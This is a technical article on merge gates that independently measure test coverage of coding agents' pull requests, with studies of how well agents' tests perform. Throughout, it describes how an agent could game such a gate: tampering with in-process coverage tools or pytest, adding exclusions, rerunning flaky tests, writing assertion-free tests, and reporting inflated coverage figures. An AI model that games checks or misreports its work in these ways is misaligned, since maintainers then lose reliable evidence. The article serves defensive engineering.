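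Separating the measuring tool from the code it measures is the hardest part. Coverage.py usually runs in the same process as the Python program, so the two share memory. Code written to interfere with the tool could therefore change the coverage data it records, even on a clean server with protected settings. Test runners have a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) points out that pytest, a widely used Python test runner, both executes the submitted code and loads submitted files, so a submission can influence its own test result.

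The stricter evaluator in that study runs the submitted code in a separate process and compares the returned values with the expected ones outside it. A merge gate can run its held-out tests the same way, but coverage is harder to separate because the tool has to observe each line in the process where it runs. The gate can load the tool and its settings from a protected location, and flag any product code that refers to the testing or coverage tools for a person to review. These steps make interference harder but don't rule it out. Measured coverage therefore protects well against invented figures, outdated reports and altered settings, but less well against code designed to deceive the tool.

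Even with separate write permissions, the gate can make the same mistakes as the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the same model may have written both the work and its checker. If the shop's maintainers had used the agent's model to write the held-out tests, it might have misread "€50 or more" as "more than €50" in both the code and the tests. The gate would then have passed the faulty code, even though the agent couldn't change the tests.

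## Measuring coverage of the changed lines

A gate that controls its own settings can measure coverage itself, but it has to measure the changed lines separately from the rest of the program. A pull request is usually small compared with the program it changes, so coverage of the whole program can be high even when the tests ran little of the new code.

### How a tool records what ran

Coverage tools rely on instrumentation, which means additions to a program, or to the software that runs it, that record which lines or branches execute. Suppose the online shop calculates its shipping charge like this:

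```
1  def shipping(total):
2      charge = 4.90
3      if total >= 50:
4          charge = 0
5      return charge
```

Python runs line 1 when it loads the file. The test with the €60 order then runs lines 2 to 5.

Coverage.py collects this information while the program runs. The Python interpreter reports each line it executes to Coverage.py, which saves the file name and line number in a small database, usually a file named `.coverage`. Handling a report each time a line runs can make a program very slow. Newer versions of Python offer a faster method that lets Coverage.py turn off reporting for a line after the first report. Coverage.py uses this method by default from Python 3.14.

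Coverage.py finds the lines that could have run by reading a table of line numbers that Python stores with the compiled program, leaving out text that only documents the code. Any remaining line that is not in the database counts as missed.

Coverage.py measures branches by recording pairs of line numbers. The €60 order goes from line 3 to line 4. An order of €20 would go from line 3 straight to line 5, but the shop has no test for that. The one test runs all five lines but takes only one of the two branches.

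Other tools change the program itself. The Java tool JaCoCo adds probes to bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program (Hoffmann, 2011, *Control Flow Analysis for Java Methods*). Each probe is a few instructions that set one entry in a list from false to true. JaCoCo puts a probe at every exit from a function and, where several paths lead to the same instruction, on each of those paths.

A Java version of the shipping function would need three probes: one on the path from line 4 to line 5, one on the jump from line 3 to line 5, and one at the exit. The €60 order sets the first and the last. The program can reach the first probe only through lines 2, 3 and 4, so JaCoCo can infer that those lines ran even though they have no probes of their own. Because JaCoCo needs so few probes, a program typically runs less than 10% slower, though its files grow by about 30%.

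Clang, a compiler for C and C++, adds instrumentation when it compiles the program. Clang's *Source-based Code Coverage* describes how to produce a coverage report. The developer compiles the program with two extra options and runs it, and the program writes a file of raw counts when it exits. A second tool merges and indexes one or more of these files, and a third combines the index with the compiled program to produce the report. Clang counts how often each region of code ran. A region can span many lines, and one line can contain several regions, for example when it combines several conditions.

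| | Clang | JaCoCo | Coverage.py |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the instrumentation goes | Into the program, during compilation | Into the compiled bytecode, at runtime | Into the interpreter's reporting, at runtime |
| What it records | How often each region ran | Whether each probe ran at least once | Line numbers, or pairs of them for branches |
| How it finds executable lines | From the source code | From line information in the compiled files | From Python's table of line numbers |

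When an error interrupts a function, Clang may mark a later line as executed even though it never ran, while JaCoCo can count instructions as missed even though they ran just before the error. According to JaCoCo's *Coverage Counters*, a line counts as executed if at least one of its instructions ran, and error handling doesn't count as a branch.

Upgrading the coverage tool can change the percentage even when neither the program nor its tests have changed. JaCoCo's *Change History* lists releases that stopped counting some compiler-generated code. A gate should stick to one version and measure the main branch again after an upgrade.

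### Coverage as a formula

The three percentages that matter for a gate are simple ratios:

- **Line coverage** = executable lines that the tests ran ÷ all executable lines
- **Branch coverage** = branches that the tests took ÷ all branches
- **Changed-line coverage** = added or altered executable lines that the tests ran ÷ all added or altered executable lines

The shipping function has line coverage of 5/5 (100%) and branch coverage of 1/2 (50%). If the pull request changed only lines 3 and 4, changed-line coverage is 2/2 (100%). None of these ratios measures whether the test would fail if the charge were wrong.

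A displayed percentage may also combine line coverage and branch coverage. For one pull request in May 2026, the results service Coveralls (2026) showed total coverage of 82.319%, which pooled the 72,758 of 86,331 lines that the tests had run (84.28%) with the 8,951 of 12,928 branches they had taken (69.24%). A team that sets a floor, the lowest percentage its gate accepts, needs to know whether the floor applies to lines, branches or the pooled total.

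### A change of 200 lines

Suppose a larger repository has 10,000 executable lines, the tests run 8,000 of them, and the team requires total coverage of at least 75%. An agent adds 200 lines and some tests, and reports 90% coverage. When the gate runs the tests, they execute 60 of the new lines.

Total coverage is now 8,060/10,200, or 79.0%, so the pull request passes. But changed-line coverage is only 60/200, or 30%. Nearly all of the covered lines are in the old code, and the agent could have added up to 666 lines without any tests before the total fell below 75%. A rule that allowed the total to drop by one point would also have let the change through, because the total dropped by only 0.98 points.

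covgate, a tool that applies coverage rules to changed lines, gives a similar example in its documentation. If a 10,000-line program has 85% coverage, 200 untested lines bring it down only to 83.3%, well above a floor of 80%.

High total coverage is weak evidence that the tests ran the latest change. *A Large-Scale Study of Test Coverage Evolution* (Hilton, Bell and Marinov, 2018) examined 7,816 builds of 47 projects and found no correlation between the coverage of a change and the coverage of the whole program.

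Changed-line coverage can also mislead, because it depends on which lines are counted. If the agent's pull request also excludes 120 of the 140 lines that the tests didn't run, only 80 changed lines are counted, and the same 60 executed lines make up 75% of them instead of 30%.

| What the gate computes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total coverage | 8,060 ÷ 10,200 | 79.0% |
| Changed-line coverage | 60 ÷ 200 | 30% |
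| Changed-line coverage with the agent's exclusions | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% |
| Changed-line coverage with the main branch's exclusion rules | 60 ÷ 200 | 30% |

The agent's tests are the same in every row. Taking the exclusion rules from the main branch restores the 30% if the agent can't exclude lines in some other way.

### Deciding which lines count

Exclusions can greatly change a coverage percentage even when nobody means to mislead. PMAT's *Coverage Policy*, last updated in April 2026, gives two figures for the same code-quality toolkit. The check that can block a change measured 96.03% coverage of 20,394 lines, just above the required 95%. A second check, which only informs the developers, measured 73.14% coverage of 324,456 lines.

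Both figures are correct, but the blocking check counts only about 6% of the lines that the broader figure includes. If the tests ran the same lines for both, they covered about 72% of the code that the blocking check leaves out.

PMAT lists each exclusion in a table, most with a reason. Some are permanent, such as test files and benchmarks. Others cover live production code, including about 91,000 lines for the command-line interface, with roughly 65% coverage. The policy calls these exclusions a form of selection bias and names the release in which each should be counted again. A team that can't yet meet its floor everywhere could do the same, so that anyone who sees a figure such as 96% can check which code it leaves out.

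PMAT's developers had also put markers in the code that tell the coverage tool to skip roughly 8,100 functions. According to the policy, many of the markers were pasted into new files out of habit, and some hide code that needs tests. PMAT's gate runs with a setting that disables the markers.

Maintainers of Python projects can similarly disable the comment `# pragma: no cover` in the gate. By default, Coverage.py excludes any line with this comment. The developer hugovk notes in *TIL* that the setting `exclude_lines` replaces the default list of exclusions, so the comment stops working unless the team lists it again. A newer setting, `exclude_also`, only adds to the default list, so the comment still works.

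Maintainers should also check how much each approved pattern can exclude. Batchelder, in *Coverage.py regex pragmas*, shows that a single pattern can exclude any file that contains a particular comment. An agent that can't edit the list of patterns can still write that comment. The gate should either omit such patterns or require a person's approval for each new use.

Coverage.py records whether excluded lines ran and applies exclusions only when it produces the report. The gate can therefore produce two reports from one test run, using the main branch's rules for the verdict and the pull request's rules for comparison. In the example, the two reports would show that the proposed exclusions raise changed-line coverage from 30% to 75%, which gives a maintainer good reason to review them.

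Excluding generated code is often legitimate, because developers test the generator instead of each file it produces. Generated code can also distort total coverage. Hilton and colleagues found that in one project, a large amount of generated code often changed between revisions but stayed the same size, which made coverage look stable. covgate's sample settings exempt a folder of generated files from the strictest rule. A folder name is weak evidence that a file was generated, since a coding agent can put code it wrote itself there. The gate can instead run the generator and exclude only files that match its output.

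### The gate's procedure

With the rules settled, the gate can process each pull request in five steps:

1. **Check out the exact revision.** The gate fetches the head commit and enough history to find the point where the branch left the main branch.
2. **Load the protected settings.** The floor, the exclusion rules and the tool's version come from the main branch. The gate deletes any coverage data that came with the pull request.
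3. **Run the tests.** The gate builds the program with instrumentation, runs the whole test suite and keeps the raw data.
4. **Map the hits to the diff.** The diff is Git's list of added, altered and deleted lines. For each added or altered line, the gate looks up whether the line is executable and whether it ran.
5. **Compare with the floor.** The gate divides the two counts, compares the result with the floor and lists the lines that didn't run.

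For the 200-line change, step 4 counts 200 executable lines, of which the tests ran 60. That is 30% coverage, below the 80% floor, so the gate blocks the change and lists the 140 lines that still need tests.

Step 2 also applies to covgate, the tool that does the comparison. It reads its floors from a file that the team keeps alongside the code, so the gate has to use the main branch's copy.

Most difficulties come in step 4. diff-cover (2026), a widely available tool, compares a coverage report with the diff and counts only lines that appear in both. If the two use different file paths, it finds no lines to count. If a statement spans several lines, the report may list only the first, so a change to the second isn't counted. diff-cover has an option that fixes this by giving each unlisted line the same number of hits as the last listed line before it.

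A whole file can also be missing from the report. Clang lets developers combine instrumented and uninstrumented code, and the uninstrumented code never appears in the report. A missing file has the same effect as an exclusion, so the gate should check that the report contains every changed source file it expects to count.

diff-cover also rounds its percentage to a whole number by default. The gate should switch on decimals or divide the line counts itself, so that 79.6% can't become 80%. Teams that want a floor for branches as well can use covgate for some languages, and diff-cover now has an option for branch coverage too.

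### Choosing a floor

Projects set different minimums for coverage. Chromium's *Code Coverage in Gerrit* describes a check that some Chrome teams use to block changes when tests run less than 70% of the new or modified lines. Teams can change this default. The project behind Bernstein's *Coverage ratchet* started at 85%. covgate's sample settings require 90% of lines and 80% of branches for a program's logic, but only 80% and 60% for its user interface, where covering the last few branches tends to require brittle tests.

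The exact figure may not matter much. Bailey and Cadar (2025), in *Code, Test, and Coverage Evolution in Mature Software Systems*, studied 13,610 revisions of nine C and C++ projects and, like Hilton and colleagues, found that most changes were either well covered or hardly covered at all. For such changes, floors of 70% and 85% would give many of the same results. Both studies cover code mostly written before coding agents became common, so a team should first run its gate for a few weeks without blocking anything, to see how coverage is distributed across its own changes.

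A percentage threshold also allows more unexecuted lines in large changes. At 85%, a 200-line change can leave 30 lines unexecuted, but a six-line change can't leave any, because five out of six is only 83%. Agents often submit large changes, so it makes sense to also limit the number of unexecuted lines, or to ask for a person's approval above that number.

Some code is hard to test, so a gate without exceptions would block sound work. Chromium lets the author of a change bypass the check by adding a reason to the description, with a category such as "trivial change" or "hard to test". That may work among colleagues, but a coding agent that writes the description can pass just by typing a reason. A person should therefore have to approve any exception the agent proposes.

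### Protecting the coverage of old code

A minimum coverage for changed lines doesn't protect the coverage of the rest of the program. If an agent deletes an old test, unchanged code can lose its coverage while the changed lines stay at 100%. Hilton and colleagues found no correlation between how well tests covered a change and whether the coverage of other code rose or fell.

Some projects therefore add a ratchet, a rule that lets total coverage rise but never fall. Bernstein combines a ratchet with its changed-line floor. The ratchet stores the highest total so far, which was 77.51% in May 2026, and software proposes a new record whenever coverage rises. The changed-line floor is also meant to rise by one percentage point a week, up to 90%. The weekly schedule is off by default, and a person has to approve each increase. Neither rule blocks anything for now, and the check on the total could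 not block a pull request because it runs only after a merge.

A strict ratchet would have caught the 200-line change, which lowered the total from 80% to 79.0%. But coverage fluctuates slightly between runs, so ratchets usually need a tolerance. Bernstein allows 0.05 points. Bailey and Cadar report that the Vim text editor project, with about 108,000 executable lines, also allows drops of less than 0.05 points, or roughly 54 lines. In a program with a million lines and 80% coverage, the agent's 200 lines would lower the total by only 0.01 points, so a ratchet with this tolerance would miss them.

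New code can also offset coverage lost elsewhere. If the agent's tests had run all 200 new lines, 40 old lines could have lost coverage and the total would still have been exactly 80%. In every project that Hilton and colleagues studied, at least one revision changed which lines the tests ran but left the total practically unchanged.

Comparing individual lines is safer. Bailey and Cadar use a category for code that the tests covered in an earlier revision but no longer cover. A gate can find such code by storing the main branch's coverage result for each line and using the diff to match old line numbers with new ones. It then lists every unchanged line that has lost coverage, and a person can decide whether the loss is acceptable.

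Detecting a loss of coverage in files that a change doesn't affect requires instrumenting the whole program. To save time, Chromium instruments only the affected files, so it can't detect losses in others.

A ratchet can also fail a change that deletes well-tested code, because the deletion can lower the coverage percentage. Codecov's *Removed Code Behavior* gives an example with ten lines, nine of them covered. A developer removes three covered lines and adds one covered line, leaving seven of eight lines covered. Coverage falls from 90% to 87.5%, even though the tests run the added line.

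By default, Codecov solves this by removing the deleted lines from the old figure too. The adjusted baseline is six out of seven, or 85.7%, so 87.5% counts as an increase. A line-by-line comparison doesn't need this adjustment, because a deleted line can't lose coverage.

Bernstein's simpler solution is to let the author lower the stored total in the same pull request, with a one-line justification. Reviewers can see the edit, which is enough if someone reads it. In a gate for coding agents, only a maintainer should be able to lower the stored total.

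### Unstable tests and parallel jobs

Developers call a test flaky if it passes in one run and fails in the next, even though the code hasn't changed. Common causes are parts of a program that run at the same time and network messages that arrive in a different order.

Bailey and Cadar ran each test suite five times. The share of revisions with mixed results ranged from 0.5% for APR, a software library, to almost 60% for the database Redis. In half of Redis's affected revisions, at least 50 lines ran in only some of the runs, and in the worst case 290 lines did. The data-transfer tool Curl dropped its coverage service in 2018 after large fluctuations.

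Bailey and Cadar count a line as covered if it ran in at least one of the five runs. This is more stable than using a single run, but also more lenient. Under any rule, the team should fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, an agent could keep restarting the gate until an unstable test pushed coverage above the minimum. Hilton and colleagues found one line that switched between covered and uncovered 128 times. To account for such lines, the gate can also run the main branch's tests several times and leave any line whose coverage varies out of its list of lost coverage.

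Large projects often split their test suite into jobs that run in parallel, each with its own report. In the May 2026 build that showed 82.319%, one job ran 16,660 of 84,271 lines, or 19.77%, according to Coveralls. Together, the jobs ran 84.28% of the lines. The gate can't add or average the percentages, because the jobs run some of the same lines. It has to combine the reports line by line, counting a line as covered if any job ran it, as diff-cover does when it receives several reports.

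An incomplete set of reports makes coverage look too low. Bernstein's build server often cancels a run when newer code arrives, and the partial report then looks like a drop in coverage. This is one reason its ratchet doesn't block merges. A gate needs a list of the jobs it expects and should wait for all of them before it computes anything. (Jobs that never ran can also make a gate pass by mistake, a problem that a later section covers.)

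The reports must also come from the same build, or the line numbers may not match. otto's *Coverage* describes a tool that collects coverage data from several machines and checks it against the build. If the two don't match, otto stops with an error instead of producing a wrong report.

### When the agent's figure differs

In the 200-line example, the agent declared 90% coverage, while the gate measured 79.0% for the whole program and 30% for the changed lines. The gate should use only the measured figures to decide whether the change can merge. It should still record the declared figure next to them, along with the revision and the lines that each figure covers.

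The agent's figure can differ from the measured one without being made up. It may be out of date, count only part of the program, as PMAT's blocking check does, or pool lines and branches, as the Coveralls total did. But a large mismatch is a warning that other statements in the report may be wrong, so a reviewer with little time could start with those pull requests. Over many pull requests, the team could also compare how often different models' figures are wrong, and on which kinds of task.

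If a mismatch between the agent's reported coverage and the measured coverage could block a merge, an agent that reported nothing would do better than one that reported a slightly outdated figure, and the team would soon lose the warning that a mismatch gives. If a match counted in the agent's favour, the gate would again rely on a number the agent chose.

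## What measured coverage shows about agents' tests

A gate that measures coverage itself can show whether the agent's tests run the code that the agent changed, which a list of changed files can't. Researchers who measured this on real pull requests found that about half of the agents' code changes came without any test changes. When a change did include tests, they often ran none of the new code that the old tests had missed.

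### Coverage with and without the agent's tests

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed product code, 2,176 (49.6%) also changed tests. Maintainers merged 62% of the pull requests that changed tests and 77% of those that didn't. The pull requests without test changes may have been simpler, but the lack of test changes clearly didn't keep many of them from being merged.

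To measure coverage, the researchers had to build each project and run its tests. They managed this for 213 merged Java pull requests from 10 repositories and 1,664 merged Python ones from 34. They ran the whole test suite on each pull request. If the agent had changed any tests, they undid those changes and ran the suite again, so the difference in coverage between the two runs was what the agent's tests had added.

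| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests ran, all measured pull requests | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests with test changes: coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| The same pull requests: coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share of them in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% (23 of 64) | 22.5% (136 of 605) |

A pull request without a coverage gain isn't necessarily bad. In Java, the existing tests already ran every changed line in 42.2% of these pull requests, so the agent's tests couldn't improve on them. In Python, this was true of only 8%. In about three quarters of the Python pull requests without a gain, the agent added tests, but they ran none of the changed lines that the old tests had missed. A gate that required only a test file would have accepted all of these.

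The Python coverage figures may be somewhat too low. Python runs a file's import lines when it loads the file, yet 58.4% of the import lines that agents added never ran during the tests. This suggests that many of the changed files never loaded. Perhaps no test used them, but a partly broken test set-up would produce the same result.

Error handling had some of the lowest coverage in both languages. Tests missed 86.0% of the added lines in Java's try-catch blocks and 81.0% of the similar lines in Python. The Java figure comes from only 43 lines, but it is far above the 16.1% missed for ordinary assignments. In Python, tests also missed 63.1% of assignments, so error handling stands out less. A gate that lists unexecuted lines could put error handling first, since a reviewer is quite likely to find gaps there.

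### Agents compared with people

Dipongkor and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether people would have done better on the same projects. Milanese and colleagues could make that comparison on 95 of their Java repositories. They ran the test suite before and after each of 3,619 merged pull requests that changed tests, and agents were involved in 1,552 of them.

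When pull requests changed both product code and tests, coverage was about the same for those involving an agent as for those with no sign of one. In a typical repository, the tests ran 50.7% of the lines in the changed classes (the units that Java code is organised into) for pull requests involving an agent, and 49.5% for the others. For newly added lines alone, the figures were 51.3% and 48.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and for the new lines the data were consistent with agents' coverage being anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower to about 9 higher.

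Agents did worse in pull requests that changed only tests. Their tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they reached, compared with 55.6% for people's tests, although both groups changed about the same amount of test code. The agents' tests covered less in 7 of the 11 repositories that had test-only pull requests from both groups, but those repositories had only 28 such pull requests with an agent and 35 without, which is too little data to rely on.

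Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, reached a conclusion more favourable to agents. They measured coverage before and after 531 commits that added tests in three TypeScript projects, 59 of them written by AI. In two projects, coverage rose slightly more after the AI's commits than after people's. In the third, people's commits raised branch coverage by 0.21 points on average, and the AI's by 0.01. The largest average gain for AI in any project was 0.18 points. The study measured coverage of the whole program, which a single commit hardly changes, so it is weak evidence either way.

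The studies seem to disagree partly because they count the contribution of agents' tests differently. Suppose a change adds 100 lines. The old tests run 70 of them, and the agent's tests run the same 70 plus 5 more. Dipongkor and colleagues would credit the agent's tests with the 5 extra lines. Milanese and colleagues also counted every covered new line that the pull request's own tests ran, which here would be all 75. By that count, the tests in agents' pull requests ran 77.4% of the covered new lines. Milanese and colleagues also left out pull requests without test changes, which made up about half of the code changes in Dipongkor and colleagues' study.

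Another reason is that agents and people often work on different projects. Milanese and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Alves and Teixeira, who found higher changed-line coverage in Python pull requests written entirely by AI than in people's. That study pooled pull requests from all repositories, which can mislead. In Milanese and colleagues' own pooled data, pull requests with and without an agent changed tests almost equally often, but within a typical repository the rates were 55.0% with an agent and 45.8% without. Pooling hid the difference because developers used agents mostly in projects that test less.

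The project probably matters more to test coverage than whether an agent wrote the change. The gap between Java and Python in Dipongkor and colleagues' data is over 34 points, much larger than any gap Milanese and colleagues found between agents and people. A team should therefore measure its own pull requests before it decides how far to trust agents' tests.

### When testing is the whole task

Agents can reach high coverage when asked only to write tests. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed all the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. Claude Code's tests ran 92.6% of the lines on average, Cursor's 91.3% and Codex's 87.3%, compared with 76.2% for the original tests. None of the projects had more than 10,000 lines, and the agents used models from 2026, so these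 results don't contradict the low figures for real pull requests.

The researchers also studied the records of 675 Codex runs on 225 of the projects. In 376 runs (55.7%), Codex never tried to measure coverage. It ran its tests and fixed the failing ones, which showed that the tests passed but not which code they had missed. In 103 runs (15.3%), it left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped something it should have tested. A prompt that warned about such failures improved most of the results in a trial on 41 projects.

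Low coverage therefore comes partly from missing feedback, which the coverage tool and the gate's list of unexecuted lines can supply. The risk is that an agent may clear the list with tests that run the lines without checking their results.

### Tests that check nothing

Suppose the online shop's shipping function contains the fault from the earlier example, so that line 3 reads `if total > 50` instead of `if total >= 50`. The agent writes this test:

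```
def test_shipping():
    orders = [20, 50, 60]
    for total in orders:
        charge = shipping(total)
        print(charge)
```

The test runs all five lines of the function and takes both branches, so line and branch coverage are both 100%. It includes an order of exactly €50 and prints the wrong charge, €4.90. The test still passes because it has no assertion comparing that charge with zero.

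In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) collected 86,156 test patches from 33,596 agent pull requests to find out how common such tests are. Each patch is everything that one pull request added to one test file. They searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing tools and sorted the patches into eight categories.

| What the added lines contain | Rating |
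|---|---|
| No assertion | Weak |
| Only checks that a result exists | Weak |
| Only true-or-false assertions that compare no value | Weak |
| Only checks that the code called a stand-in for another component | Weak |
| Only a comparison with a saved copy of earlier output | Weak |
| A comparison with an expected value | Strong |
| A check for an error, a type or an item in the result | Strong |
| Two or more kinds of strong check | Strong |

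They rated 80.2% of the patches weak. Patches for new features had strong checks less often (18.2%) than patches for bug fixes (25.6%).

The 80.2% figure makes agents' tests look worse than they were, because a patch that adds no assertions counts as weak even if the test file already has good ones. New test files give a fairer picture because the patch contains the whole file. The share of new files with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of all the pull requests, so its results strongly affect the total. The patches date from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's agents may do better.

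Automatic sorting by text pattern agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches. Even a correct label is little evidence that an assertion is the right one. If the shop had a function that returned true when shipping is free, a true-or-false assertion for a €50 order would catch the fault but count as weak. The agent's original test would count as strong because it compares the charge on a €60 order with zero, but it misses the fault.

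Milanese and colleagues found far fewer tests without any check than Banik and colleagues did. Among the individual tests that agents' pull requests added, 6.4% had no assertion or other explicit check, compared with 10.6% in the other pull requests. The two studies don't conflict, because Milanese and colleagues accepted any assertion, including the kinds that Banik and colleagues call weak, and looked at single tests in merged pull requests up to April 2026. Part of the difference between agents and people may arise because people more often put assertions in shared helper functions, which this count leaves out.

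How often an agent writes empty tests, which pass whatever the code does, also depends on the model. In Yan and Kjolstad (2026), *TensorBench*, seven agents extended a program for numerical computing and wrote their own tests. In most tasks, they were instructed not to run those tests. Two language models judged the tests and flagged empty ones at a rate of 25.5% for Qwen3-Coder and 17.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other five agents, which used Claude and GPT models, the judges found problems of any kind in at most 1.5% of runs.

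Pasternak and colleagues got more direct evidence than these models' opinions by replacing the body of every function with a stub, code that does nothing useful, and rerunning the tests. A test that still passes evidently doesn't depend on what the function does. 13.5% of Claude Code's tests still passed, as did 12.3% of Cursor's, 8.1% of Codex's and 10.7% of the original tests, so agents as a group were no worse than people.

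Some of those tests may be sound. In C++, a stub can return a default value such as zero, so a test checking that a €60 order ships free would pass by coincidence. In Python, the stub returns `None`, which does not equal zero, so the same test would fail. This may be one reason the rates were lower in Python than in the other two languages.

An assertion can also require incorrect behaviour. In 75 of the 675 Codex runs (11.1%), the final tests contained faulty checks. Some preserved behaviour that Codex had recognised as wrong, and others were too loose to establish what they were meant to test. In the shop, a check of the first kind would assert that shipping on a €50 order costs €4.90. It would pass now and fail as soon as someone corrected the code.

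A gate can easily flag new tests without assertions for a person to review, as Banik and colleagues suggest. Blocking them automatically would be too strict, because some tests have a good reason to contain no assertion, and an agent could get past the block just by adding an assertion that is always true. The approval rule for changed assertions already covers existing tests that lose all their assertions, which are rare. In Milanese and colleagues' data, agents' pull requests removed every explicit check from 0.79% of the existing tests they modified, compared with 0.49% for the other pull requests.

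### Checked coverage

Instead of counting assertions, a tool can trace which code affects the values they check. Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Checked coverage*, proposed a measure that does this:

**Checked coverage** = statements that influenced a value some assertion checked ÷ all statements that could influence one

The tool records a test run and works backwards from each assertion. It collects every statement that supplied data for the checked value or decided whether such a statement would run. This set is called a dynamic backward slice. Any statement outside every slice counts as unchecked, even if it ran.

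Schuler and Zeller's example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers and counts how often the program calls it. The function has six statements that could be in a slice. The test compares the returned number with the expected one. Four statements influenced the returned number. The fifth didn't run, because it handles the case where the other number is larger. The sixth ran and updated the call count, but no assertion checks the count. Checked coverage is therefore 4/6, or 67%, while ordinary coverage of the same six statements would be 5/6, or 83%.

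The gap can be much wider. A test in Jaxen, a Java library, passes a series of text patterns to a parser but never checks the results. It ran 83% of the parser's statements, but checked coverage was 0%. The test still served its purpose of finding patterns with syntax errors, since those would have made the parser fail. But no other test in the project's main suite used that parser, so it could have returned entirely wrong results without causing any test to fail. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) reports that in experiments with checked coverage, an average of 24% of the executed statements influenced no check.

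When Schuler and Zeller added a single assertion that the parser's result was not empty, checked coverage rose from 0% to 65%. A weakness of the measure is that an assertion can raise it sharply while checking very little. In the five-line test above, asserting in the loop that `charge` is not `None` would raise checked coverage of the shipping function from 0% to 100%, because every step that sets the charge influences the value, but the test would still pass with the wrong charge on a €50 order.

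*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) measures how often tests run a decision in a program without checking its outcome. The paper's tool, Veritas, forces a decision to go the other way and reruns the tests that reached it. If a test fails because of the change, the tests check that decision. In eleven Java projects, 18% of the branch outcomes that tests covered could change without any test failing. Of the outcomes that the slicing method counts as checked, 19% could change unnoticed. In 4,763 other cases, a test detected the change but slicing did not count the outcome as checked.

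Only some of the 18% are gaps that a better assertion would close. Of the 22 outcomes the researchers examined closely, half needed a new input, as the shop's €60 test does. In about a third, the forced change made no difference to the program's results, so no test could have detected it.

Checked coverage is hard to use in a gate. According to Rahman and colleagues, the original Java slicing tool needs a version of Java from before 2014, and a newer tool produced no result on three of the eleven projects. Forcing decisions, a form of mutation testing, worked on all eleven. Mutation testing introduces small faults to see whether the tests detect them.

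### Does higher coverage mean that tests find more faults?

Researchers have argued for years about how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find faults. Rahman and colleagues summarise *Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) as finding that coverage is a poor guide to how many faults a suite detects when suites of the same size are compared. A large suite usually covers more code and finds more faults than a small one, so without that comparison, an effect of size can be mistaken for an effect of coverage. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn warn in *Where Tests Fall Short* (2025) that statement coverage alone may lead to detecting only 10% of faults.

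One objection to the 2014 comparison is that teams normally raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing only suites of equal size removes much of the benefit that a coverage requirement is supposed to bring. The comparison shows whether coverage is useful apart from the number of tests, but a team wants to know whether the code is safer after the agent has written enough tests to pass the gate.

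Pasternak and colleagues' results also suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. Codex wrote an average of 47 tests per project, compared with 263 in the original suites, but its tests had higher line coverage (87.3% against 76.2%) and detected more of the small faults the researchers had introduced (72.4% against 62.5%). Codex also wrote more assertions per line of test code, so the comparison can't separate the effect of coverage from that of better checking.

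Rahman and colleagues tested the effect of checking more directly by weakening the assertions in existing tests, and fault detection fell in every project. They also found that faults were 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points more likely to escape the tests in code controlled by decisions that could be reversed without making any test fail than in code controlled by checked decisions. Differences in assertions could therefore explain much of the weak link between coverage and fault detection, because two suites can run the same lines but differ greatly in how much of those lines' behavior they check.

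The dispute matters less for a merge gate, because low coverage is much better evidence of inadequate tests than high coverage is of good ones. A test can hardly detect a fault in a line it never runs. In the earlier example of a 200-line change with 30% coverage, the tests had no realistic chance of finding a fault in the other 140 lines, so blocking the change was right whichever side is correct about the correlation. If the agent then adds tests that run all 200 lines, the gate still has to check whether those tests would fail if the code were wrong.

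## Checking that the tests can fail

The gate can check whether an agent's tests can fail by running them on faulty code. For a bug fix, the faulty code is the version before the fix. For other changes, a tool can introduce faults. Both methods check only the agent's tests, so the gate also needs tests from someone else to check the agent's code.

### Running the new test on the old code

A test for a bug fix should fail before the fix and pass after it. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025) calls such a test a bug reproduction test. Suppose the online shop's main branch wrongly charges €4.90 for shipping on an order of exactly €50, and an agent corrects `total > 50` to `total >= 50`. A test that checks for free shipping on a €50 order fails on the old code and passes on the new code. A test with a €60 order also runs the corrected line, but it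 passes on both versions, so it would not detect the bug if it came back.

Haratian, Akar and Tüzün (2026), in *ADAPT*, built a tool that runs this check on tests an agent writes for existing pull requests. A merge gate can follow the same steps:

1. Copy the new tests into a separate workspace that has the full Git history.
2. Install the new version of the program and run the tests, which must pass.
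3. Install the version from before the change and run the same tests. At least one must fail.
4. Measure changed-line coverage again, counting only the tests that failed on the old code and passed on the new.

Step 4 stops an agent from raising coverage with tests that would have passed anyway.

The agent can also use these results to improve its tests. If no test passes on the new code, the assertions are probably wrong, and if none fails on the old code, the tests are too general to detect the change. With this feedback, an agent using GPT-5-mini produced at least one valid test for 383 of 426 pull requests (89.9%). Its workspace contained neither the Git history nor the developers' tests for the change, so it couldn't copy those tests.

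Google runs a similar check on Passerine, its internal bug-fixing agent. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes a review step that runs the agent's new test on the buggy code and rejects the patch if the test doesn't fail. Another step then runs the test on the fixed code. A test can fail for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelled name, so the first step can also have a language model judge whether the failure shows the reported bug.

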